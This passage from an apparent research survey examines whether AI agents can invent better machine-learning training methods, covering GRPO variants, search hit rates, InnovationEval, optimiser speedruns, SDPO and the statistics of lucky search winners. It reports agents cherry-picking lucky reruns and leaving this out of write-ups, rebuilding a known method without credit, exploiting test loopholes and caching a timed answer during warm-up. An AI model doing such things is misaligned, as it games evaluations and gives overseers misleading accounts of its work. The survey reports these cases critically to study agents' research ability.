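$$\sigma_{\text{analytic}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_j r_j^2 - \mu^2}$$

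This looks different from GRPO's $\sigma$, but multiplying out the square in GRPO's formula gives the same expression, apart from $\epsilon$, so the supposedly new mechanism is the original one. AV-GRPO also sets a minimum for $\sigma$, penalises badly formatted answers more heavily and puts less weight on keeping the model's answers varied. Any gain over GRPO must come from these changes or from others made during the search. Xia and colleagues do attribute the gain to a combination of changes and not to the scaling alone.

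The fourth step, VM-AV-GRPO, contains a more substantial idea. Suppose that one of eight answers is correct and gets a reward of 1, three are properly formatted but wrong and get 0, and four are badly formatted and get −1. The group's mean is −0.375, so the wrong answers are above average, and GRPO reinforces them. VM-AV-GRPO computes the mean and spread from the properly formatted answers only, and gives the others a fixed penalty:

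| Answer | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage in VM-AV-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.98 | +1.73 |
| Well formatted but wrong | +0.54 | −0.58 |
| Badly formatted | −0.90 | fixed penalty |

The figures leave out a smoothing term that steadies the mean when few answers are usable, and an adjustment for the length of wrong answers. The method is still GRPO, with a sensible fix for a real fault. A good engineer might have made the same fix after a day of looking at training logs.

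VM-AV-GRPO scored 52.5, a gain of 4.6 points. Of that gain, 3.3 points came from five problems in one competition, AIME 2025, where the share of the 30 problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 26.7% to 43.3%. The search used the same benchmarks to choose its winner, which makes a lucky result more likely.

The second descendant scored well below GRPO, but the winning method descended from it. A search that kept only improvements would have dropped it, which is why an archive keeps weak candidates. In 11 of 21 rounds, the parent that eventually had the best descendant was not the highest-scoring parent. Noise could produce some of this pattern, because a method that scored badly by chance will tend to have children that score better.

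### Observed hit rates

In 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a simple search in which an agent edits the training code of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the edit if the model predicts text better. In about 700 experiments, the agent kept about 20 changes. Karpathy reported that together the changes cut a larger model's training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a compute multiplier of about 1.12. If the 20 changes contributed equally, each cut training time by about 0.6%.

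| Search | Counted as an improvement | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-Arch | Beat DeltaNet at 20 million weights | 1,350 of 1,773 | 76% |
| ASI-Arch | Also beat it at 340 million weights | 105 of 1,773 | 5.9% |
| POISE | Any gain over GRPO | 24 of 63 | 38% |
| POISE | A gain of at least 2 points | 5 of 63 | 7.9% |
| ASI-Evolve, reinforcement learning | Beat GRPO at 4 billion weights | 10 of 300 | 3.3% |
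| ASI-Evolve, reinforcement learning | Also beat it at 14 billion weights | 3 of 300 | 1% |
| autoresearch | Kept by the agent | about 20 of 700 | about 3% |

The 5.9% for ASI-Arch is a minimum, because nine in ten designs that passed the first test never got the second. If the untested designs had passed the second test as often as the tested ones, the rate would be 53%.

These rates are far higher than in the AutoML-Zero experiments, where a random program beat a hand-designed learner about once in ten million tries. But they depend on starting from a good program and making small changes to it. POISE's hit rate falls by a factor of five when the required improvement rises from any gain to two points, and only one of its 63 variants gained more than four points.

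None of the roughly 2,800 candidates in these searches is known to have come close to a tenfold gain in efficiency. If they were independent draws, this would suggest that the hit rate for such gains is below about one in a thousand. That limit is weak, because at ten GPU-hours per test a large company could afford to find such a method even if the rate were one in a million. The limit also may not apply to other kinds of methods, since nearly all the candidates were variations on DeltaNet, GRPO or a small standard language model.

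### Where selection stalls

Si and colleagues gave their search two tasks, with no restriction on the kind of idea. The first was to find a better way to train a small model to solve maths problems. The search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the winning idea, which was mostly a simplification. It found that an older rule without GRPO's extra safeguards worked better here, and then tuned the settings.

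The second task was to train a small GPT-2 model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. The search cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, a 1.8-fold speedup. People competing on a public leaderboard had reduced it to 2.1 minutes, a 17-fold speedup. The search lasted only ten rounds, while the leaderboard had run for much longer, so the gap is weak evidence of what a longer search would achieve. But Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early, and only Claude Opus 4.5 was still improving in the later rounds.

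More ambitious ideas are also riskier. On the GPT-2 task, GPT-5's changes to ordinary settings left the average error unchanged at 3.25. Its changes to the algorithm raised the average to 3.89, which is far worse. But they also included its best result, 3.17, so a search that avoids riskier changes would miss the candidates most likely to matter.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, studied 121 searches on mathematical and programming problems and found much wasted effort. Adjusting numerical settings was the most common kind of edit, although structural changes were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to ones they had deleted earlier in the same line of descent. On the mathematical problems, the researchers took programs from the middle of a run and tuned their constants with a standard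 statistical method, using 24 tests each. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best program the full search found. Gains late in a search also may not fully carry over to new data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that when AlphaEvolve designed small classifiers that read Gemini's internal activity, its later programs grew complicated and their gains on new data were smaller than expected.

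One remedy is to switch to another search method once the language model stops finding improvements. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 propose architectures until the designs stopped improving. In a second stage, the model divided its best design into slots with several alternatives for each, and an ordinary evolutionary search tried the combinations. On a task with images projected onto a sphere, the model alone reduced the error to 45.1%, and the second stage reduced it to 38.7%. The second stage didn't help on two of the 17 tasks. Jeong and colleagues think the language model stalls because each of its proposals is close to an independent guess, so the proposals don't systematically reveal how several choices interact.

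Yu and colleagues pair the language model with a statistical model that predicts each candidate's score and the uncertainty of that prediction. The search then tests candidates that look either good or informative. On Karpathy's autoresearch task, this reduced the error 2.4 times as much as a language model that only reflected on its own results. Yu and colleagues distinguish such exploration, which tests uncertain candidates the search can already propose, from discovery, which lets it propose new kinds of candidate. The statistical model helps mainly with exploration, since it can predict little about a candidate unlike any in its data.

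### Training the proposer on its own results

The searches described so far change what the language model reads but not its weights. The results could instead be used to train the model to propose better methods. Si and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-30B, an open model. In each round, the model proposed 128 ideas for the GPT-2 task, and each idea ran on eight GPUs for up to 25 minutes. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for the ideas that scored well. The 68 rounds used up to 29,000 GPU-hours in total.

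Training the model improved its average idea but not its best one. At the start, 51 of the 128 ideas either replaced one standard method of rescaling a network's signals with another or averaged the weights from several points in training. By the end, 119 used one of these two simple tricks. The model also reasoned less before each proposal, probably because long reasoning led to complicated ideas whose code often failed and scored zero. Even after training, the average score was below the unmodified starting program's.

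The objective is partly to blame. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, whereas a search needs only one excellent candidate. Jiang and colleagues use an objective that favours high scores:

$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log E\left[e^{\beta V}\right]$$

where $V$ is a candidate's score and $\beta$ sets how strongly the best candidates count. Suppose that one proposer always scores 0.6, while another scores 0.5 nine times out of ten and 1.0 the tenth time. The first has the better average, 0.6 against 0.55. With $\beta = 10$, the second is worth 0.78 and the first still 0.6, so training favours the proposer that occasionally does something remarkable.

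The training happens while the search is running, on the single problem at hand, an approach called test-time training. A small model with 8 or 14 billion weights learns to suggest what to change, and a much larger model, whose weights stay fixed, writes the code. This split lets the small model's training concentrate on strategy. On a puzzle about packing irregular shapes, training only the small model cost 58% less than training a 120-billion-weight model to do both jobs, with nearly the same score. With a stronger model writing the code, the system scored 91.9 on this puzzle, above the best human solution on record at 89.1.

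A trained proposer can beat strong earlier solutions, at least on problems like the four that Jiang and colleagues chose. All four have fast, exact tests, such as checking whether a program packs the shapes or timing how quickly it runs. Each run used up to 3,840 candidates. Testing that many learning methods at ten GPU-hours each would take 38,400 GPU-hours, and the scores would be much noisier.

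## Tests of whether AI systems can invent methods that are new to them

A language model that proposes a good training method may only be reproducing one from its training data. To test whether it can invent one, researchers need a method that works but is absent from that data. They also have to test quickly, because the next generation of models will probably be trained on the paper that describes the method. Several groups ran such tests in 2026.

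### The method that InnovationEval asked agents to match

The research group Epoch AI built a test, InnovationEval, around a paper from January 2026. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe how two agents did on it, one running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each agent got 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. It had to invent a new technique for post-training (the phase after pre-training, in which a language model practises particular skills), write the code, run the experiments and report the results. Epoch AI then compared each agent's gain with that of the January paper's method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which neither model had seen.

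*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced SDPO to fix a weakness of GRPO, the algorithm that POISE also started from. GRPO gives each answer a single advantage. If a long program crashes because line 73 divides by zero, training makes every line of it less likely, including the good ones. If all the answers in a group fail, they all get an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from them. A crash usually produces an error message that points to the mistake, but GRPO doesn't use it.

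SDPO uses that message as follows:

1. The model writes an answer $y$ to a question $x$.
2. The test environment returns feedback $f$, such as an error message. If another attempt at the same question succeeded, the feedback can include that solution.
3. The same model reads the question and the feedback, then goes through its original answer again and works out how likely it would now be to write each token. It does not write a new answer.
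4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards its probabilities with the feedback.

The objective is

$$L(\theta) = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ stands for the model's probabilities for the next token, $y_{<t}$ for the part of the answer already written, and KL for a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Training treats the second set as fixed, so that the model can't lower the objective by learning to ignore the feedback. In effect, each token $y_t$ gets its own advantage:

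$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, the task is to write a Python function that returns the numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `range(1, n + 1)` and gets the feedback not to include n. Suppose the model gave the "+ 1" a probability of 0.9 before the feedback and 0.09 after it. The advantage of that token is the logarithm of 0.09/0.9, or about −2.3. Tokens unrelated to the feedback get an advantage close to zero, so training barely changes their probabilities.

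On a set of competitive programming problems, SDPO raised a model with 8 billion weights to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. It reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. The second reading adds little computing time, because a model can score an existing answer much faster than write one. On science questions and tool use, SDPO scored 70.2% against GRPO's 66.6%, although the only feedback there came from successful attempts at the same question.

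The idea is good, but it is close to earlier work. Distillation, in which one model learns to match a stronger model's probabilities, is an old technique, and by 2024 researchers were applying it to answers that the weaker model had written itself. Hübotter and colleagues mainly added the observation that a model can be its own teacher when it is shown the feedback. InnovationEval therefore didn't require a discovery on the scale of the Transformer.

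### What the two agents produced

Neither agent found anything comparable to SDPO. Sol achieved a small improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. On a generous reading, this was 35% of SDPO's gain. But Sol's method made training much slower, and part of its score came from repeated runs unrelated to the method. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and excluded the repeats, the improvement fell to 15% of SDPO's gain. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

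Both agents made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. The transcripts show that they recognised the problem. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some of the scores, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described at length mechanisms that did very little, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was deliberate, but either way a person would have to check every result before relying on it.

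Epoch AI also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out while the test was in progress and whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its write-up didn't mention SDPO, but it had searched the starting code for that name during the work. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. In another experiment, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts did as well as the original SDPO.

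If an agent can't get SDPO to work when it knows that SDPO works, it would probably also have discarded the idea if it had thought of it unaided. A failure on InnovationEval can therefore come from poor experiments as well as poor ideas.

The test also has no human control group. Epoch AI picked a paper that had succeeded, and many good researchers with the same budget would probably have found nothing as useful. One of Hübotter and colleagues' training runs on science questions took about 24 GPU-hours, so the budget of 3,000 GPU-hours would allow only about 125 runs of that size. Even a researcher or AI system whose ideas worked one time in 100 would have more than a one-in-four chance of finding nothing in 125 independent tests.

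### The optimiser speedrun

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by the AI company Prime Intellect in August 2026, covers many more attempts at a narrower task. The company ran 18 models a total of 153 times, each time with eight H200 chips and no internet access. The agents had to train a language model with 124 million weights to a fixed level of error in as few steps as possible, mostly by improving the optimiser. The script they started from needed 3,290 steps, and the best human result was 2,600. The agents knew that a better method existed, but not what it was.

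Fable 5 reduced the number to 2,726, which is 564 of the 690 steps between the starting script and the human record, or 81.7% of the gap. Other models did much worse:

| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap closed | Days of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
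| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

These improvements were real. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times from random starting points that it couldn't change, and the average result had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would reach about once in a thousand tries. Prime Intellect added these rules because agents in earlier runs had abused the statistical test. An independent language model also checked every run hourly until hundreds of its reports had found no cheating.

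But no run produced a fundamentally new method. The changes that worked all resembled published ones, such as limits on the size of weights and updates, or a learning rate that stays high for longer. The gains were also modest. Fable 5 needed 17% fewer steps than the starting script, and the human record needs 21% fewer. If each step takes as much computing as before, even the record is a compute multiplier of only about 1.27.

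Almost every model thought of the same winning ideas, so the models differed in how they tested them. Weaker models rejected a whole family of ideas after a single run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice rejected a useful technique this way. Stronger models tested borderline results on three random starting points and retried failed ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 eventually began trying pairs of changes that were harmful individually but helpful together. In 42 runs, agents discovered that the same program with the same starting point gives slightly different results each time, which Prime Intellect had deliberately not told them.

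Some agents also tried to save GPU time by reasoning about a simplified version of the problem. The optimiser in the starting script repeats a short calculation to even out the size of an update across directions. Kimi K3 tuned the constants in this calculation until, in theory, it evened out the updates almost perfectly. In real training, the new constants raised the error from 3.2868 to 3.2890. The agent could not have predicted this from any existing theory.

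Prime Intellect was surprised by the lack of novelty and doesn't know whether the models or the task caused it. The task could well be part of the reason, because it rewards agents for accumulating small gains, and a radically different optimiser might need weeks of tuning before it beat a recipe that people had already refined. Prime Intellect found in a few trial runs that agents were slightly more creative without a tool for searching papers. But even without internet access, a model keeps what it learned in training. Since the winning ideas were close to published ones, the study is better evidence of how well agents can develop known ideas than of whether they can produce unknown ones.

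### Why another speedrun test gave a much lower figure

In NanoGPT-Bench, a test by the company Intology, agents recovered less than 10% of the progress that people had made over five months on training the same kind of small model. The agents also had eight chips and no internet access, but they had about 2.7 days, according to Prime Intellect.

The two percentages differ partly because the tests used different run lengths and models. The 81.7% comes from the best run of the best of 18 models, Fable 5, which ran more than three times as long as Intology's test. After one day, that run had closed about 41% of the gap. The choice of models matters even more. In Prime Intellect's study, GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap and Kimi K2.7 7%, so a test without the newest models would have produced a figure close to Intology's.

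The percentages also measure different things. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that records in the original speedrun came from changes to the architecture, then to attention and how work was split between chips, and later to the optimiser and low-level GPU code. Five months of that progress can therefore include many kinds of work. Prime Intellect counted training steps, so its agents gained nothing by making each step faster and could concentrate on the optimiser.

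Between late 2025 and early 2026, four official speedrun records credited an AI agent alongside a person. METR considers the agents' contributions relatively shallow. One agent improved the way a GPU routine reads memory, for example, and another merged several operations into one. In July, METR (2026) estimated that a 1% improvement takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour. After spending more than $10,000 on agents, it concluded that they make more progress than people only on budgets below some threshold between zero and $3,000.

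### How often agents do something new

A speedrun is only one task, and its best solutions may happen to combine familiar ones. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for novelty across 36 tasks. Seven of the tasks involved developing models, and the others ranged from speeding up software to solving puzzles. Seven AI models attempted each task three times, with 2 to 12 hours per attempt. Li and colleagues then examined each model's best solution to each task, 252 in all.

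Only three of these solutions, or 1.2%, used an approach that clearly went beyond the established ones. The most common kind, with 111 solutions, added several known techniques to a standard method. Another 16 exploited a loophole in the test, and half of those came from GPT-5.5. Loopholes were therefore about five times as common as new approaches. In a related experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to speed up a calculation called SHA-256. It computed the answer during the untimed warm-up and returned the stored result once timing began.

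The three new approaches also used familiar parts. Kimi K2.7 predicted the next frame of a video by estimating how things were moving, shifting the last frame accordingly and correcting the remaining errors. GLM-5.2 found a way to build a circuit that compares numbers without any spare bits, and LongCat-2.0 noticed that a few bits in one part of a neural network had an unusually large effect. Only the video solution comes close to being a better learning method. All three models had lower average scores than Claude Opus 4.7, which ranked first overall.

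The figure of 1.2% may be too low. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the solutions into categories, and people checked only the ones it had labelled as new, so they would have missed any new idea it mistook for a combination of old ones. Agents also got no reward for novelty. Each task started from a deliberately poor program, so an agent could score well by applying textbook improvements.

*AutoLab* (2026), the source of the tasks, had already tested 17 models and found that success depended less on the quality of an agent's first attempt than on whether it kept measuring and revising. Li and colleagues got further gains by changing the instructions around an agent. After every five saved changes, they reminded it to consider whether it had stopped making progress and, if so, to try something structurally different. On one task, the agent responded by rewriting its Python program in C, and its score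 rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. The reminder was enough to prompt a bigger change, but rewriting a Python program in C is a standard technique.

### Research questions without a score

All these tasks gave the agent a number to improve, which much research lacks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do research without one in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other asked for a way to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike the kind it was built to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and additional money for GPUs. The people who wrote the two papers then graded the results as if they were reviewing for a leading conference.

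Both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The engineering was fine, since the agents repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments without human help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who had made a prediction had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents also started with sensible ideas, similar to those the human authors had tried first. Originality got 3 out of 4 for one paper and 2 for the other, which got no higher mark in any other category.

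The agents went wrong when they tested those ideas. They tried the most ambitious ones on small or artificial datasets, got disappointing results and dropped them. The agent with the question about personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tested a handful of signals inside the model, found none that helped, and concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents ended with more than half of their running budget unspent.

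The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents needed to start again with a better experiment, but they mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims. Unlike the agents in InnovationEval, they didn't fake anything. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The team's summary, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledges that two of the team's leaders are known for taking one side in the debate about self-improvement. They think agents will speed up work with a measurable target, but that this won't lead to explosive progress.

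That conclusion may be too pessimistic for the search in this scenario. Progress can be measured, since a better learning method should reach lower error with the same compute, and an agent looking for one doesn't have to write a convincing paper. But it does have to decide which ideas deserve a larger test after a bad first result. Both of Kirgis and colleagues' agents were bad at this, as were the weaker models in the speedrun.

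### Who had the ideas for GPT-6 Astra

Outside tests can't show what happens inside a company that gives its agents far more compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how its staff use coding agents, provides some evidence on this. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI's researchers said the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mainly from people.

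The answers differed between teams. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas and said the models had helped carry them out. Those in pre-training said they had developed some of the solutions together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one of them said it had suggested important ideas. This is the most interesting exception in the report because pre-training is where a new general learning method would matter most, but it is one person's recollection, and OpenAI did not describe the ideas.

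People may tend to credit themselves, and it can be hard to tell who thought of what in a long exchange with an agent. But other parts of OpenAI's evidence agree. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), which covers an earlier report by the company, notes that agents rarely did high-level planning between January and August, though they did more of the other stages of research over that period. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that in the autumn agents still struggled with research judgement and planning experiments. One pre-training researcher told OpenAI that he was better than the models at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

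### Discoveries in mathematics and algorithms

Any conclusion from these tests that AI systems can only recombine what they have read has to account for their results in mathematics that same year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, and says that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems. In October, OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of math problems at once, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #190*.

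Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of how long a valuable idea can go undiscovered. On 20 November 2026, 167 years after Bernhard Riemann stated it, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but Claude was well ahead of him by the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Twelve days later, Anthropic published Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem, a question about infinite-dimensional spaces that had been open for decades.

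Two of the year's results are closer to the present subject because they are new methods and not only new proofs. The usual way to multiply two numbers of $n$ digits by hand takes about $n^2$ steps. Mathematicians had brought this down to about $n \log n$ and widely believed that no method could do better. In October, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes very slightly fewer steps. It published another for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and had also taken about $n \log n$ steps since the 1960s. In November, OpenAI proved that in a standard model of computation the Fourier transform needs about

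$$n\sqrt{\log n}$$

operations and no fewer. For a list of a million numbers, and leaving aside constant factors, that would reduce 20 million operations to about 4.5 million.

No model could have remembered these algorithms, because nobody had written them down. The algorithms are therefore good evidence that an AI system can give a reasonable probability to a method outside its training data. Singhal and colleagues' experiment with the Miller–Rabin test could not establish this. People had studied both problems intensively for half a century, so the models weren't making easy improvements in a neglected field.

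### How far this carries over to learning methods

The results in mathematics do not transfer directly to machine learning, partly because a computer can check a proof with certainty, while a training run gives a noisy score. A mathematician can also, in principle, derive a proof from axioms by thought alone, but whether an optimiser works well depends on what text is like and how large networks behave, which no one can derive that way. Kimi K3's better constants were a small mathematical success, but they made training worse. An AI system that is excellent at mathematics may still need as many experiments as anyone else to find out which of its ideas work.

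However, some of the work of inventing learning methods is mathematics. For example, someone who found a way to compute attention exactly with far fewer operations could prove it correct before training anything. The October results make such discoveries more plausible. Like AlphaEvolve's faster routines, these discoveries would give a compute multiplier without changing what the model learns, but possibly a larger one.

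The tests of invention are also out of date. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the strongest models that Epoch AI could test fairly, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released better ones since. InnovationEval can't show whether GPT-6 Astra would have invented SDPO, because Astra's training data probably included descriptions of it. Epoch AI plans to repeat the exercise with other papers, but for now no public test fairly measures whether the newest models can invent a training method.

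It is also unclear how new a powerful method would have to be. The Transformer was a huge advance, but attention was already in use by 2014 as an addition to networks that read text one step at a time. The Transformer's designers removed the step-by-step processing and kept the attention. A strict judge might have classed the Transformer as recombination, along with SDPO and the video predictor from Kimi K2.7. Agents mostly combine known techniques, but this is therefore only weak evidence against the scenario.

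The size of the agents' gains matters more. In these tests, the best agents saved 17% of training steps and achieved 15% of the gain from one good human paper. How agents respond to unpromising early results also matters. Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO after a few bad experiments, although it had probably read that the method works. It would have had even less reason to continue with an unknown method.

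## How to tell a better method from a lucky result

A computer can check a formal proof exactly. Every line must follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so the check gives the same result each time. A valid proof also covers every case of the theorem, including those nobody will ever try. Mathematicians could therefore accept Claude's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis without reading all of it.

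Nothing similar exists for the claim that one learning method is better than another. Someone has to train models with both methods, on particular tasks and at a particular size, and compare the scores. The candidate's measured advantage is then roughly a sum of four parts:

$$\text{measured advantage} = q + a_{\text{task}} + b_{\text{size}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $q$ is the candidate's general advantage, $a$ is its extra advantage on the chosen tasks, and $b$ is its extra advantage at the chosen size. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is luck, which comes mostly from the random starting weights and the random order of the training examples. A new seed (the number that fixes these random choices) changes only $\varepsilon$, so repeated runs with different seeds average out the luck but not the errors from the choice of tasks and size.

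### The best of a thousand worthless candidates

Luck does more damage in a search than in a single comparison, because a search keeps the highest score. Suppose that $n$ candidates all have no real advantage, and that luck follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The chance that one candidate scores less than $z$ standard deviations above the mean is $\Phi(z)$, so the chance that all of them do is $\Phi(z)^n$. The average of the best score follows from this:

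$$E[\text{best}] = \sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\; n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve. For 1,000 candidates, the answer is about $3.2\,\sigma$. This makes sense, because about one draw in a thousand from a bell curve lies more than 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. If luck typically changes a model's accuracy by half a point, the best of the 1,000 will seem to be 1.6 points better than the method it started from.

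| Worthless candidates | Best score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

A small real improvement can easily get lost among these. If one of the 1,000 candidates is truly better by one standard deviation, it comes first in only about one in 60 searches. If it is better by five standard deviations, it comes first about 95% of the time.

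Usually the candidates do differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much. If real quality varies between candidates with variance $s^2$, and luck with variance $e^2$, then on average

$$\text{real lead} = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2} \times \text{measured lead}$$

where the lead is the winner's distance from the average candidate. When quality and luck vary equally, half the lead is real.

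Hu and Tang also had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points above the model's accuracy on questions it had not used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In related runs, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first were improvements.

The calculation for worthless candidates assumes that each one's luck is independent, which can overstate the problem. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) examined their own program, which tried dozens of standard models on a table of data and reported the best test score. Reporting the best score inflated accuracy by at most 0.27 points, about a fifth of what a formula for independent luck predicted. The program tested every model on the same examples, so an unusually hard set lowered all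 the scores without favouring any model.

Their program appeared to beat two rivals on 59.4% of datasets, but after Zhang and Zhao corrected the comparison, it won on only 34.3%. Choosing by test score accounted for 4.8 points of that drop. Most of the rest came from unequal computing time, since the program typically ran for 120 seconds when its limit was 60. ASI-Arch's best designs had a similar unfair advantage over DeltaNet.

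### What fresh seeds and a final test cost

The usual way to correct for luck is to rerun the best candidates on new seeds and ignore the scores that got them chosen. The agents in InnovationEval inflated their results by keeping their luckiest runs, and Prime Intellect required eight new runs for each record to prevent this. If luck gives a single run's score a standard deviation of $\sigma$, averaging $m$ runs reduces it to $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$.

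In the search where one candidate in 1,000 has a real advantage of one standard deviation, giving every candidate 16 runs would take 16,000 runs. Testing each candidate once, then giving the best 100 another 16 runs each, would take only 2,600. The second round raises the chance of picking the real improvement from one in 60 to about one in three. Most of the remaining failures happen in the first round, where the real improvement has only a 39% chance of reaching the top 100.

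Rerunning a search's best candidates can correct lucky scores, but it doesn't remove chance entirely. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched for extra rewards, such as one for picking up an object, that would help an agent learn tasks in small grid worlds. An evolutionary search and a random search together used 1,440 training runs, and he then used another 120 to retest the three best candidates from each on new seeds. All three from the evolutionary search scored lower, with the leader falling from 0.71 to 0.59. All three from the random search scored higher, and one of them now had the best score of all. Picking the top scorers favors lucky runs, which can explain the falls but not the rises, so some of the changes were probably due to chance too.

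He then tried the winner from each search on a task that neither search had used, and the evolutionary search's winner did better. The reruns had, if anything, pointed to the wrong winner, because they measured performance only on the original tasks.

A final test on unused data can take little compute when each evaluation does. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 new questions, which took a tenth as many evaluations as the search. This removed the average overstatement and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. But a search that required each change to pass a second test ended up no better than one that kept whatever scored highest. An accurate final score protects people from relying on a bad method without helping the search propose a good one.

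### DiscoGen: new tasks for the final test

To address the error from the choice of tasks, researchers must instead develop a method on some datasets and judge it on others. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoGen, a system that generates tasks with this split. It covers 14 areas of machine learning and can produce about 100 billion variations. An agent may change only certain parts of a learning method, such as the objective or the optimiser. After the agent has finished, DiscoGen creates the final test using datasets the agent has not seen, and restores all the files the agent was not supposed to change.

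Goldie and colleagues tested agents running three open models, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Even when they compared only programs that worked, the standard human methods did better overall. Judging by the ratings, the human methods would beat the strongest agent, which ran DeepSeek-V3.2, 54% of the time on the datasets it had worked with and 71% of the time on new ones. The algorithms that scored best during development generally transferred poorly to new datasets.

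One discovered objective for language models did transfer. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score $z$, and ordinary training converts these scores into probabilities $p$ and raises the probability of the correct token $y$. The discovered objective is

$$L = \mathrm{CE}_{0.05}\big(10\,(z - 0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}_y),\; y\big) + 0.01\,H(p)$$

It subtracts 0.1 from the correct token's score and multiplies all the scores by 10. CE is cross-entropy, the usual objective, except that the 0.05 sets the correct token's target at about 95% instead of 100%. $H$ measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities, so the last term penalises a wide spread.

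If only two tokens are plausible and the correct one scores 0.5 higher, ordinary training treats its probability as 62%, while the new objective treats it as 98%. If the correct token scores only 0.1 higher, the new objective treats the two as tied.

This is an odd recipe. The subtraction comes from face recognition, which aims to push different faces far apart, but in language several words may be equally good. The last term also encourages the certainty that the 95% target discourages. Yet the objective scored close to the best on the text used to develop it and on new kinds of text. Goldie and colleagues picked it as an example because it transferred especially well, so even this result involves some selection.

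### Anthropic's automated researchers

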